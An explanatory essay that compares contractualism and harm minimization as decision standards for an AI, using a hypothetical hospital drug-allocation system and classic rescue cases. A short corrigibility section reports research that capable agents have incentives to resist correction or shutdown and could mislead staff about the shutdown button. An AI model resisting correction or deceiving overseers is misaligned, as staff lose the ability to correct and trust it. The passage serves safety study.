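# Justifiability to individuals and harm minimization in AI: cases where they prescribe different actions

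## Two standards for what an AI should do

Contractualism, the moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Harm minimization, a close relative of utilitarianism, holds that the right action is the one that causes the least total harm, summed over everyone. Philosophers developed both as accounts of how people should act, but a designer could build an AI agent around either. A *contractualist agent* acts only on principles that no affected person could reasonably reject, while a *harm-minimizing agent* chooses the action with the lowest expected total harm.

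Researchers already give language models contractualist instructions. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for the moral reasoning of language models, reduces Scanlon's theory to the question of whether each affected person could reasonably accept the principle behind an action, given its burdens and benefits. A prompt in *OMIT the Action* (2026), a study of whether models favour inaction, tells the model to reason strictly as a Scanlonian and to pick the option "whose grounds are least reasonably rejectable overall". The *MoReBench* question has a yes-or-no answer, whereas the prompt treats rejectability as a matter of degree.

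The two standards agree much of the time. For example, both forbid a hospital to let a patient die so that a porter can finish a break. The standards *differ in verdict* when they permit, require or forbid different actions in the same case. They *differ only in explanation* when they select the same action for different reasons. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he presented in 2025, Scanlon locates the deepest contrast between his view and utilitarianism in the explanation, which differs even where the conclusions match. Someone supervising an AI can see a difference in verdict in its behaviour, but a difference in explanation may stay hidden until circumstances change and the reasons favour different actions. Some critics doubt that contractualism has an explanation of its own to offer. Their *redundancy objection* is that whatever makes a principle rejectable already makes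 the act wrong.

### The hospital system and the harm-minimizing rule

Suppose an AI system runs part of a hospital. It allocates scarce drugs and schedules operations and other treatment, and the staff can stop it at any time. It rates the size of harms on a scale where a death counts as 100.

| Harm to one person | Size |
|---|---|
| Death | 100 |
| Paralysis of both legs for life | 50 |
| Paralysis of one leg for life | 20 |
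| A day of severe pain | 1 |
| A day's delay to a minor treatment | 0.1 |

The numbers are stipulations. Someone who would put a paralysed leg at 40 can do so without changing how either standard works.

If the hospital system is a harm-minimizing agent, it computes for each available action $a$

$$H(a) = \sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}(a)\, h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the size of harm $k$ and $p_{ik}(a)$ is the probability that person $i$ suffers that harm if the system does $a$. The inner sum gives one person's expected harm. The outer sum adds up the people. The system then does whatever makes $H(a)$ smallest.

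Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug. A patient named Ana has an infection that will kill her with probability 0.5 unless she gets the full course. Divided into small doses, the same drug would spare sixty other patients a day of severe pain each. Giving it all to Ana leaves sixty people in pain, so $H = 60 \times 1 = 60$. Dividing it leaves Ana untreated, so $H = 0.5 \times 100 = 50$. The system therefore divides the drug. If there were only forty-nine other patients, it would treat Ana.

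The formula has no place for who suffers the harm, or for whether the system caused it or merely failed to prevent it. It also gives everyone equal weight, which is a choice. Economists and AI researchers often defend sums of this kind with a theorem by John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out in order to criticize its use. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, has preferences that obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that all the people share the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever every person does. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

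$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because a risk-neutral chooser who did not know which person she would be should give each possibility the same probability. The harm-minimizing agent uses a narrower standard, since it counts benefits only insofar as they prevent harm. But it still relies on the theorem's weakest assumption, that different people's losses can be measured on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think any such comparison needs a further moral justification that utility theory cannot supply, and the hospital's table relies on such comparisons without that justification.

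### The contractualist test

A contractualist agent has no total to compute. It puts principles through a test, which the philosopher Jussi Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, lays out clearly enough to turn into steps:

1. State a principle that would permit the act. A principle, for Scanlon, is a general claim that certain considerations are sufficient reason to act in a certain way in circumstances of a certain kind.
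2. List the alternative principles, and work out what life would be like for people in each position if everyone lived under each of them. These lives are the "standpoints".
3. For each standpoint, state the *objection*: the reason a person there has, because of how the principle would affect his or her own life, to reject it.
4. Compare the strongest objection to the principle with the strongest objection to each alternative. Someone can reasonably reject the principle if there is an alternative to which nobody has an equally serious objection.
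5. If the principle falls, try another that would permit the act. If they all fall, the act is wrong and the agent does not do it. If one survives, the agent may do it.

In Ana's case, the act is dividing the drug, and the principle might be that a hospital may divide a life-saving drug whenever this spares enough other patients a day of pain. Ana's objection is that she would face an even chance of death. The obvious alternative is a principle that requires the hospital to treat the patient in mortal danger, and the strongest objection anyone has to it is a day of severe pain. Ana can reasonably reject the first principle and nobody can reasonably reject the second, so the system must treat her. It makes no difference whether sixty patients or six thousand would be in pain, because step 4 compares only individual objections. This is the *bilateral reading* of the test. In 2025 Scanlon gave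 it up for a *counterbalancing reading*, on which equivalent reasons of different people offset one another and the number of people affected can matter.

When Scanlon says that Ana can reasonably reject a principle, he means that she has sufficient reason to reject it, given everyone else's reasons. He uses "reasonable" as we do when we call a belief reasonable given the evidence, not as a synonym for "decent". The strength of a reason also doesn't always match the size of the harm. Scanlon is inclined to agree with the British philosopher Derek Parfit that the reason to relieve someone's pain can be stronger the worse off that person would otherwise be. The harm scale is therefore only a rough guide for a contractualist agent, whereas a harm-minimizing agent decides by it alone.

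Scanlon's test may give no answer. He allows that facts about whether a reason is sufficient may not be fully determinate, and he claims only a partial ordering for his theory, consisting of yes-or-no answers to whether a given reason is sufficient to reject a principle in the face of given opposing reasons. A harm-minimizing agent that has the probability and size of every possible harm always has an answer, though it may be a tie. Scanlon's test also sorts acts into permitted and wrong without ranking the permitted ones, so a contractualist agent needs another way to choose among them. It could choose the permitted act with the lowest harm total. This agent would depart from the harm-minimizing agent only where contractualism forbids the least harmful act.

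### What may count as an objection

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) lists three constraints that Scanlon places on reasons for rejecting a principle: the reasons must be personal, individual and generic.

A personal reason comes from what living under the principle would do to the objector's own life. One of the sixty patients can cite his own day of pain but not the pain of the other fifty-nine. The hospital's statistician cannot object that sixty days of pain is a bad total, since no one lives through the total. This restriction accounts for most of the difference between the two agents, and it can look arbitrary to discount a bad state of affairs just because it is spread across many people. Scanlon defends the restriction by appealing to the purpose of justification. He wants an account of morality that explains why people should take its demands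 seriously, and his explanation is that morality lets them live together on terms each has good reason to accept. Someone who complains can be told that the principle takes her reasons for objecting as seriously as anyone else's, whereas citing the total would not address her reasons. Readers who are not drawn to that reply will find little else to support the restriction, and Scanlon acknowledges that he does not see how to give it a deeper justification.

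Ana also cannot object that she has a right to the drug. Contractualism aims to explain what rights people have and why those rights should matter to others, so an objection that starts from a right would assume what the theory has to explain.

Personal reasons can include more than harm, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. Suppose the hospital has ten doses for twenty equally sick patients, and one rule gives them to the ten white patients while the other draws lots. Expected deaths are the same, so $H$ is the same, and an agent that minimizes harm using the table above has no preference between the rules. A patient excluded by race can reject the racial rule because it treats her race as a reason to deny her a dose, which the lottery does not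 do. A defender of harm minimization can add "disrespect" to the table and give it a number. It is hard to say whether that repairs harm minimization or borrows the rival standard's reasoning, because the answer depends on whether the number has any basis other than the patient's objection.

Contractualism also requires reasons to be generic. A contractualist agent considers what people in a given position commonly have reason to want, and sets aside the tastes of the particular person in it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a city that must remove hazardous waste and warns residents to stay indoors. One resident, Curious, goes to look because of the warnings and breathes in the chemicals. She would have been safer if the city had kept the removal secret. But people in general have strong reason to want information about dangers and control over their exposure, so her unusual curiosity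 doesn't give her grounds to reject the policy of warning residents. Generic reasons make the test usable for a machine that knows little about each patient, but if a patient's considered values are unusual, the system may weigh a typical patient's reasons instead of hers.

Hospitals also treat infants and people with severe dementia, who cannot assess reasons or raise objections. Suikkanen describes the usual solution, in which a trustee rejects principles on such a person's behalf, and notes that it remains controversial. A harm-minimizing agent does not have this problem because it can count the harm to anyone who can suffer.

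### Why the test applies to principles

The harm-minimizing agent judges one action at a time, whereas the contractualist agent judges principles, because people have reasons to care about what others are generally permitted to do to them as well as about the effects of any single act.

The most important of these reasons is *security*, a term Scanlon takes from John Stuart Mill. It means a person's justified confidence that others will not treat them in certain ways, which is more than not being treated that way on one occasion. Scanlon's example is privacy. People want strangers to stay out of their homes, and they also want to be able to count on it. Promises work similarly. They would be worthless if a principle let people break them whenever a third party would gain more than the promisee lost, but a person in desperate need could reject a principle that never allowed an exception. The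 defensible principle lies somewhere in between, and Scanlon does not think anyone can state in advance exactly where. In the hospital, a patient with an operation on Tuesday has arranged leave from work and childcare. A system that moved her whenever another patient would benefit slightly more might reduce harm each time, but patients could no longer rely on the dates they were given.

Small effects can also accumulate within a single life. Parfit pointed out that an act of pollution which shortens each person's life by less than a minute seems trivial until many people do it. The same happens to those who act: one rescue costs little, but a principle that demanded a rescue every day would consume the rescuer's life. (Scanlon now adds that in most pollution cases an individual act is wrong because it violates an established and justified norm, since its own consequences are negligible.)

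A harm-minimizing agent can take some of this into account. If moving the Tuesday patient will make others anxious, their anxiety goes into $H$. But a breach that nobody will discover makes no one anxious, so $H$ includes no harm that counts against it. An agent that adopted a rule only because following it usually reduces harm will break the rule whenever doing so would reduce harm further. Philosophers call this the collapse of rule utilitarianism into act utilitarianism. Scanlon argues that his theory avoids this collapse. Patients object to a principle that *permits* secret breaches because under it they could not justifiably be confident of anything, and their objection does not depend on what this particular breach causes.

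### Before the harm or after it

Step 3 of the test does not specify when the objector speaks. Suppose the hospital can give a new sedative to ten thousand patients. The sedative will spare each of them a day of severe pain but kill exactly one, and nobody can know beforehand which one.

An *ex ante objection* rests on a person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. The sedative exposes each patient to a 1-in-10,000 risk of a harm of size 100, an expected harm of 0.01, but spares them a certain day of pain, a harm of size 1. No patient has a strong objection, so the principle permitting the sedative is acceptable. An *ex post objection* rests on the harm someone ends up suffering. One patient has died, and her objection is stronger than anyone's objection to a day of pain, so the principle is rejected. The harm-minimizing agent compares a total harm of 100 from giving the sedative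 with 10,000 from withholding it, and gives the sedative.

Suikkanen calls the result of the ex ante calculation a person's "burdensomeness expectation", which is the sum of the burdens the principle could bring her, each multiplied by its probability. On the harm scale, this is the inner sum of $H(a)$. An ex ante contractualist agent can therefore calculate the same expectation for each person as a harm-minimizing agent, but it then compares these expectations one by one instead of adding them across people in the outer sum.

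The sedative example makes the ex ante version look better, but Suikkanen's other example, adapted from Scanlon, favours the ex post version. A health policy selects a few people at random and forces them into painful, dangerous medical experiments for everyone else's benefit. If the benefit has a value of 100 and a probability of 0.999, and the experiments have a value of −1000 and a probability of 0.001, each person's expected value is 99.9 − 1 = 98.9, which may well be better than life without the policy. Hardly anyone then has grounds to object ex ante, but the people in the experiments clearly do ex post. Scanlon took the ex post side in his 1998 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists, including Scanlon, now favour ex ante evaluation or some mixture. The term "contractualist agent" therefore covers several designs, and anyone who claims that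 such an agent would act in a certain way needs to specify which design they mean.

### Contractualist reasoning and agreed rules

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "contractualist" in a broader sense, which covers bargaining between self-interested parties as well as the theories of Scanlon and John Rawls. They propose that AI systems should follow standards that stakeholders negotiate and agree on, with different standards for different roles. For example, an assistant avoids harmful language, and a self-driving car obeys the rules of the road. Where stakeholders have reached no agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree to.

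Such a system need not do any contractualist reasoning, because people work out which rules they can accept and the machine follows them. Doctors, patients' groups and insurers might well agree that the hospital system should minimize expected harm, which would make it a harm-minimizing agent with a fairly agreed rule. Conversely, a company could install a contractualist agent in the hospital without asking anybody. The main advantages that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim for agreed rules are practical: no developer has to be unusually benevolent, and a machine has only a limited set of constraints to learn. Neither advantage applies to a machine that decides for itself which principles people could reasonably reject, and its developers must trust it to judge everyone's reasons.

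The two ideas sometimes overlap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want developers to justify an AI system's standards to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject, and *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* has agents simulate a hypothetical agreement by taking each standpoint in turn. Scanlon somewhat regrets calling his theory "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement, when in his view it rests on facts about the reasons people have. A self-sacrificing patient might agree to a principle that treats her terribly, and Suikkanen explains that this is one reason why Scanlon's test depends on what she could reasonably reject, not on what she would agree to.

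### Corrigibility

Whichever rule the hospital system follows, the staff may come to think it is making a mistake. Corrigibility is the disposition to let developers or operators correct, modify or shut down an agent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, say it involves at least four things. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. A hospital system that obeyed the shutdown button but misled the staff about when to press it would therefore not be corrigible. Soares and colleagues argue that most goals give a capable agent an incentive to resist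 correction, because it will usually achieve more of its goals if it keeps running with them unchanged. They found no way to specify an agent's goals that met all their requirements, even for the simple case of a shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a later attempt at the problem, reports little progress in the decade since on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

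## Whether justifiability adds anything to harm

Ana can reject a principle that lets the hospital divide her drug, because under it she has a 50% chance of dying. A sceptic will ask why anyone needs the principle if the danger to Ana already makes it wrong to divide the drug. A contractualist agent's extra reasoning would then only lead it back to a fact it had at the start.

The philosopher Judith Thomson raised this objection in 1990, using the example of torturing babies for fun. Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, counted seventeen philosophers who made similar objections to Scanlon's book. As a numbered argument, it runs:

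1. People can reasonably reject any principle that permits torture for fun, and they can do so because of some feature of torture, such as the victim's agony.
2. That feature is enough by itself to make torture wrong, and to give everyone sufficient reason not to do it.
3. If so, the fact that someone could reject the principle adds nothing to the explanation of why torture is wrong, or to the reasons against it.
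4. The same holds for every other wrong act.
5. Reasonable rejection is therefore redundant.

The feature in step 1 could be a broken promise or a violated right instead of a harm. Scanlon cites Thomson as holding that a person's claim to keep his own organs is simply a moral fact. So even if the objection succeeds, harm minimization could still be false.

### What wrongness is and what makes acts wrong

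In an early reply, *Scanlon's contractualism and the redundancy objection*, Philip Stratton-Lake (2003) argued that Scanlon was explaining what it *is* for an act to be wrong, and that his critics had misread him as explaining what *makes* acts wrong. For example, a stove makes a pan of water hot, but the water's being hot consists in its molecules moving fast, and nobody thinks the stove makes the molecules redundant. In the same way, the victim's agony makes torture wrong, and torture's being wrong consists in the fact that people could reasonably reject principles permitting it.

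Stratton-Lake saw that this did not solve the whole problem, because Scanlon also held that an act's wrongness is itself a reason not to do it. If wrongness is the same thing as rejectability, then rejectability must be a reason in addition to the agony, and the critics can repeat that the agony was reason enough. Stratton-Lake advised Scanlon to give up the claim that wrongness provides a reason.

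McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?*, replied that taking this advice would not save Scanlon from the redundancy objection. They think that if he takes it, "wrong" can only mean that there are sufficient moral reasons against the act. (Stratton-Lake told them he had not gone that far.) But then "principles that nobody can reasonably reject forbid torture" and "there is sufficient moral reason not to torture" state the same fact, and the first is just a wordier way of stating it. The same cruelty counts against both torturing and rejecting the ban.

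McNaughton and Rawling also showed that the test is easy to word wrongly. A ban on gratuitous torture is not reasonably rejectable, and it does not forbid murder for hire. If a principle permits whatever it fails to forbid, this unrejectable principle permits murder for hire, so a test that condemns an act only when no unrejectable principle permits it would not condemn murder for hire. A test that condemns any act permitted by *some* rejectable principle condemns too much. People can reasonably reject a ban on gratuitous whistling, which permits telling the truth, so this test would condemn truth-telling. Stratton-Lake's next paper, *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy*, avoids both results by counting acts as wrong if the principles permitting them are rejectable *because* they permit such acts. Anyone programming a contractualist agent would need to include this condition on why the principles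 are rejectable.

Scanlon himself abandoned the position that Stratton-Lake was defending. In 2004 he wrote that he should not have described contractualism as an account of the property of wrongness, and that he could drop the claim without affecting the rest of his theory. Parfit quotes the passage in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* and argues that the original claim was a mistake. If "wrong" means "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", then saying that acts disallowed by such a principle are wrong is a concealed tautology, which people could accept whatever their moral beliefs. Parfit prefers to say that the harm makes a principle rejectable, and that this makes the act wrong in the ordinary sense, as something that warrants remorse and indignation. Rejectability is then a higher-level feature that groups together agony, broken promises and much else.

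This version is substantive, but it again makes rejectability a ground of wrongness, which exposes it to step 3. Parfit has to answer that the higher-level feature unifies the others. It may well do so, but harm minimization is also meant to unify them, so the question becomes which theory does so better.

### Whether the test needs moral answers to begin with

Suikkanen separates two complaints that the numbered argument combines. *Procedural redundancy* is the complaint that the test takes moral judgments as inputs and so merely returns them. *Motivational redundancy* is the complaint that people who already have sufficient reason not to torture don't need the further reason that torture is unjustifiable.

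The procedural charge starts from objections such as "that would be cruel" or "that would create vast inequalities", which already look moral. Scanlon's restriction to personal reasons rules out the inequality objection, since a bad distribution doesn't happen to any one person. Ridge (2001), in *Saving Scanlon*, had made this restriction his main defence. He thought the redundancy objection might be sound if the reasons for rejecting principles had to be *agent-neutral*, meaning they make no reference to the person who has them. But Scanlon's reasons are *agent-relative*, such as my pain or the damage to my plans. Cruelty does happen to someone, so it needs a different treatment. Suikkanen replaces "cruel" with what it describes, severe physical or psychological damage, and then uses the test to determine whether anyone had strong enough reasons to justify inflicting it.

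The remaining issue is how to weigh burdens. Scanlon thinks it wrong not to save someone from a dire plight when doing so requires only a slight or moderate sacrifice, and the critics say that only our moral intuitions tell us what counts as moderate. Suikkanen answers that we can instead consult our intuitions about what each of us has reason to avoid in our own lives, and that these intuitions can be corrected. For example, people who reject a demanding duty to help may be picturing constant interruptions, but taxes and fire departments can provide much of the help without such interruptions.

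Tamra Frei was not satisfied with this kind of answer. Paletta (2014), in *The Structural Competence of Contractualism*, quotes her as arguing that an agent-neutral principle for deciding which objection is strongest would explain everything, so the redundancy would only have moved back a level. Without such a principle, people must make an "intuitive judgment", and Frei concludes that Scanlon is not really a contractualist. Paletta accepts that there is no fixed standard but denies that this makes the judgment arbitrary. What is reasonable depends on the setting. For example, a judge may put her family first at home but not in court.

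Paletta is right about the judge, but knowing that family loyalty has no place in a courtroom looks like moral knowledge. Scanlon now comes close to conceding this. He says that whether an interest is relevant to a decision is, broadly speaking, a moral question. He thinks this is no problem as long as contractualism can answer it, which it may not always do. He also admits that the comparisons of reasons can be less clear than the verdicts they are supposed to explain. For example, almost everyone agrees that a man may keep an organ that would give a stranger more years of life than it gives him, but hardly anyone could say as confidently how the reasons on each side compare.

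So the procedural charge partly succeeds. How much it matters for a machine depends on where its judgments about reasons come from. If developers trained the hospital system on people's verdicts about right and wrong and then had it estimate the strength of each objection, its contractualist test might do little more than repeat those verdicts. If the system instead learned what patients want for their own lives, and why, it would have a basis for reasoning that is independent of those verdicts.

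### Whether unjustifiability is a further reason

Torture is a poor example for testing the motivational charge, since most people cannot imagine needing another reason not to do it. Ridge (2003), in *Contractualism and the new and improved redundancy objection*, nevertheless used it to defend contractualism. In Suikkanen's reconstruction, the victim's agony gives her a reason to reject principles that permit torture, and this reason is agent-relative because the agony is hers. The torturer will not feel it, so her reason is not automatically his. Under contractualism, her reason bears on what he should do because he has reason to act in ways he can justify to her.

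A critic can reply that everybody has some reason to reduce anyone's suffering, and that this reason applies to the torturer directly. Suikkanen suggests that this reason is surprisingly weak. It is rational to give money to a charity that prevents torture, but it is also rational to spend the money on a film, whereas nobody thinks it is rational to torture someone. This is a fair point about people, but a harm-minimizing agent has no personal pursuits that compete with reducing suffering. Its developers can make it give full weight to everyone's suffering, so Ridge's gap between the victim's reason and the torturer's does not arise for it.

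Suikkanen's better argument concerns drunk driving. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still acted wrongly, but he has hurt nobody, so the reason against his act can't be an injury it caused. People could reject a principle permitting drunk driving because of the injuries that would result if everyone were free to drive drunk. In this case the reasons for rejecting the principle are not present in the individual act, so step 4 is false.

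This is an effective reply to critics who appeal to harm that actually occurs, but not to the harm-minimizing agent, which counts expected harm. For the hospital system, even a small chance that skipping a safety check would kill a patient counts against skipping it, whether or not the patient turns out to be fine. To separate justifiability from expected harm, the example would need a driver who *knows* that the road is empty.

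The pain an act causes does not settle whether it is wrong, either. Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, points out that her dentist hurts her fairly often without doing anything wrong, while somebody who stamps on her foot for fun does wrong. In Paletta's example, betraying a friend to prevent a terrorist attack is still disloyal and painful but may be justified. Both cases count against step 2, because a feature that makes one act wrong may not make another wrong. But a harm-minimizing agent also weighs the pain against the healthy teeth and the prevented attack. Hieronymi adds that the person who stamps on her foot neglects her interests and also denies her standing to help determine the terms on which people live together. She thinks most people will find this account attractive once they see it clearly, though she grants that some may disagree.

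In his 2025 paper, Scanlon distinguishes two questions for a moral theory. The *question of content* is about what it is for an act to be right or wrong. The *question of acceptance* is about why people should treat moral standards as normally overriding when deciding what to do and what they may demand of others. A complete and consistent list of wrong acts would leave the second question open, since it might only record what a society had drilled into its members.

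This gives contractualism a purpose even if a list of rights could reproduce all its verdicts, but not an advantage over harm minimization, which has its own answer. Jeremy Bentham thought that only utility could give words like "right" and "wrong" any meaning. And some philosophers will say that an act's wrongness is reason enough not to do it and needs no further explanation. A machine will follow whatever standard its developers manage to give it, so the question of acceptance is one for the patients and staff who have to live with the result.

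### What a case can prove

With sixty other patients, the harm-minimizing agent divides the drug and the contractualist agent treats Ana. This difference proves that wrongness, as the contractualist agent understands it, does not track total harm, but it doesn't prove that justifiability explains anything.

A third system could choose whatever makes the largest expected harm to any one person as small as possible. Dividing the drug leaves Ana with an expected harm of 50, while treating her leaves nobody with more than 1. The third system would therefore treat Ana however many others are in pain, even though its program contains no principles or concept of justification. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit suspects that contractualism amounts to something similar. Paletta quotes his suggestion that the principles that pass Scanlon's test may all secure a certain relative level of happiness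 for the worst off. A rule giving patients in mortal danger a right to treatment would also produce the contractualist verdict.

Further cases can eliminate some of these rivals. Suppose the hospital could move the patient with the Tuesday operation to spare someone else a slightly longer delay. The third system would move her. The contractualist agent would also consider her reason to want dates she can rely on, and would probably let her keep her date. But a system that gave patients a right to their dates would do the same, and a critic can respond to each new case by adding another right.

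Agreement between the two standards also proves little, because two properties can always occur together and still be different, as equal sides and equal angles do in triangles. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, notes that contractualism looks at effects on people's important interests, as some forms of consequentialism do, but treats them as individuals' grounds for accepting or rejecting principles. Two standards that consider the same effects will often agree. If changing one fact, such as the number of people affected, makes them disagree, then their verdicts had different explanations even when they agreed. If they agreed in every possible case, no case could settle whether justifiability was redundant, and the argument would have to rest on something else, such as the question of acceptance.

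### Fixing the measure of harm first

None of these comparisons means anything if the list of harms can change along the way. Suppose a defender of harm minimization dislikes the result in Ana's case and adds a row to the hospital's table: "leaving a patient in mortal danger untreated", with a size of $w$. If there are $n$ other patients, the totals are now

$$H(\text{treat Ana}) = n \qquad H(\text{divide the drug}) = 50 + w$$

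With $w = 15$ and sixty other patients, dividing the drug gives a total harm of 65 and treating Ana gives 60, so the system treats Ana and the disagreement disappears. It returns when there are sixty-six other patients. To remove it permanently, the defender has to raise $w$ with every new patient or make it infinite.

Almost any set of prohibitions can be rewritten as harm minimization. If each forbidden act is assigned a harm greater than all the other harms in the case combined, an agent that minimizes the new total will never do a forbidden act as long as some act remains permitted. Philosophers call this kind of rewriting "consequentializing". It shows that minimization is very flexible, but assigning the harms requires already knowing which acts are forbidden, so if contractualism identified those acts, harm is the redundant concept.

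Some effects of betraying people's trust do belong in the table. A patient who finds out that the system broke its word may lose sleep or stop coming to appointments. Counting more than these effects can also be legitimate. Mill regarded security as an especially important form of utility, and someone could sincerely hold that overriding a person's choice harms her even if she never learns of it. The problem arises when someone chooses the weights after seeing which verdict they must produce. A weight chosen beforehand will have some unwelcome consequences. If every overridden choice counts as 5, and nothing else is at stake, the system will override one patient's choice to stop other people overriding two, which a contractualist agent might well refuse to do.

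### The comparison test

A fair comparison of the two standards in a given case takes four steps:

1. Give both agents the same facts: the same available acts, the same people and the same probabilities.
2. Fix the harm measure before applying either standard. It covers what happens to people, such as death, disability, pain, delay and any anxiety that actually results. Broken trust, insecurity and overridden choice count only through effects of this kind, and no row may depend on whether an act is justified.
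3. Say which contractualist agent is meant: bilateral or counterbalancing, ex ante or ex post.
4. List what each standard permits, requires and forbids.

The narrow measure in step 2 is a choice, and a defender of a broader one can run the same test with it, provided the weights stay put. On the bilateral reading, Ana's case comes out as follows:

| Other patients | Total if Ana is treated | Total if the drug is divided | Harm minimization | Contractualism |
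|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50 | requires treating Ana | requires treating Ana |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | permits either | requires treating Ana |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | requires dividing the drug | requires treating Ana |

With forty other patients, the two standards prescribe the same action for different reasons, and the difference shows when the number rises to fifty. The row for fifty also shows why step 4 covers permissions as well as actions. The options tie on harm there, so a harm-minimizing agent may choose either. If it broke ties in favour of the sickest patient, it would treat Ana, as the contractualist agent does, and staff who saw only the system's actions would not notice that the standards permit different things.

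## Choosing between a smaller and a larger group

Ana faced death and the other patients faced a day of pain, so a contractualist agent could decide her case by comparing her objection with that of any one other patient. This comparison helps less when everyone faces the same harm. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined doctors about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug to save his life. Five other patients then arrive, each of whom would survive with a fifth of that dose. Foot thought the doctors would regretfully refuse to give the whole supply to one person, just as they would refuse to devote a whole ward to him while ambulances brought in the victims of a crash.

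This is purely a case of rescue. Whatever the hospital does, it withholds aid from someone in order to aid someone else, and it doesn't attack or use anybody. (Foot contrasted it with killing a man to use his body for medicine.)

A harm-minimizing hospital system would divide the dose among the five patients, since that leaves one person to die, a total harm of 100, while giving the whole dose to one patient leaves five to die, a total of 500. On the bilateral reading, a contractualist agent faces the same objection from each of the six people, that they will die. The five can't combine their objections, so the objections tie, and nothing in the test so far favours saving five people over one.

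### Whether the five have a complaint

Elizabeth Anscombe accepted this result. In *Who Is Wronged?*, published in the same issue of the *Oxford Review* as Foot's paper, she answered that neither choice wrongs anyone.

In Taurek's version of Foot's case, retold in Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, a man called David needs all of a drug and five other people need a fifth of it each. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, proposed flipping a coin to decide who gets it. According to Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, his reason was that we treat people with equal concern and respect only if we give each of them an equal chance of being saved. Taurek also denied that different people's losses add up. Many people's minor headaches don't amount to a migraine, he argued, because nobody has the migraine. That is true, but a harm-minimizing agent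 counts five deaths because five people die, even though nobody experiences the total.

The coin is expensive. Some philosophers have suggested a weighted lottery instead, in which each group's chance is proportional to its size.

| Policy | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1.67 |
| Divide the drug | 0 | 1 | 1 |

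The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a contractualist argument for tossing a coin to decide which group to help. If anyone objects to a fifty-fifty chance, the reply is that every alternative gives somebody a smaller chance. Lawlor takes the middle position that numbers matter but don't always decide the case.

Another of Taurek's arguments starts from what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructs it for a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. The first premise is that the arm's owner may save it rather than the other person's life. The second is that what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do. The conclusion is that it cannot be true that we ought to save the life. Parfit questions the second premise by asking whether some difference between us and the owner could mean that only we ought to save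 the life. One obvious difference is that the arm is his. The arm doesn't belong to a hospital system, so even if people may favour their own bodies, that permission doesn't apply to the system.

Taurek made an exception that could apply to many hospitals. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains it with the example of islanders who buy a rescue boat together and agree that its captain should save the greatest number. If they move around unpredictably and a volcano threatens eighty people at one end of the island and twenty at the other, each islander had an 80% chance beforehand of being among the eighty. The agreement gave everyone the best chance of rescue, so the captain has a reason to follow it. Without such an agreement, Taurek thinks she should flip a coin.

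Patients who pay for a hospital's drugs together could make the same agreement. If David and the five had not known which of them would need the whole dose, dividing the drug would have given each a 5/6 chance of survival, compared with 1/2 if the hospital flipped a coin. But someone who already knows that her illness requires massive doses would gain nothing by agreeing, and the hospital could not use Taurek's exception to justify the policy to her.

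The bilateral reading therefore leaves a designer with several options, as Scanlon notes. The hospital system could treat both choices as permissible, or it could flip a coin. The philosopher Munoz-Dardé holds that since neither choice wrongs anyone, the rescuer should do the most good and save the larger group. A system built on her view would divide the drug every time, as a harm-minimizing agent does, and only its explanation would differ. A system that flipped a coin would let the five die half the time. Even when it saved them, its reason would differ from the harm-minimizing agent's. Otsuka, who calls views like Taurek's "numbers skepticism", notes that Taurek would save the winners of the toss but deny that their greater number obliges anyone to save them.

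### The tie-breaking argument

In 1998 Scanlon tried to show, without adding anyone's objections together, that a rescuer must save the larger group. Suppose that the drug could save either David or two others, Eva and Femi. If only David and Eva were ill, their objections would balance and the hospital could choose either. If the hospital chooses the same way when Femi is also ill, he can complain that his presence makes no difference and that the hospital is not giving his life the same moral significance as the others', so his claim should break the tie in favor of saving him and Eva.

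Otsuka objected that Femi's claim breaks the tie only in combination with Eva's, since Femi's own objection is no stronger than David's. The argument therefore seems to rely on the combined claims of two people, which contractualism doesn't allow. Scanlon now agrees that he had not identified any individual with a sufficient reason to reject the principle. He says Femi's complaint about making no difference is a criticism of the bilateral reading, not a further personal reason.

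Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, adds that a weighted lottery would also answer Femi's complaint, since his presence would raise his group's chance of rescue from 1/2 to 2/3. Zhang also thinks each person's claim to rescue should grow stronger as the larger group grows, but under the tie-breaking argument Femi has the same complaint whether his group has two members or a billion. Zhang quotes Scanlon himself as writing in 2002 that aggregation was the part of his book that seemed to him least satisfactory.

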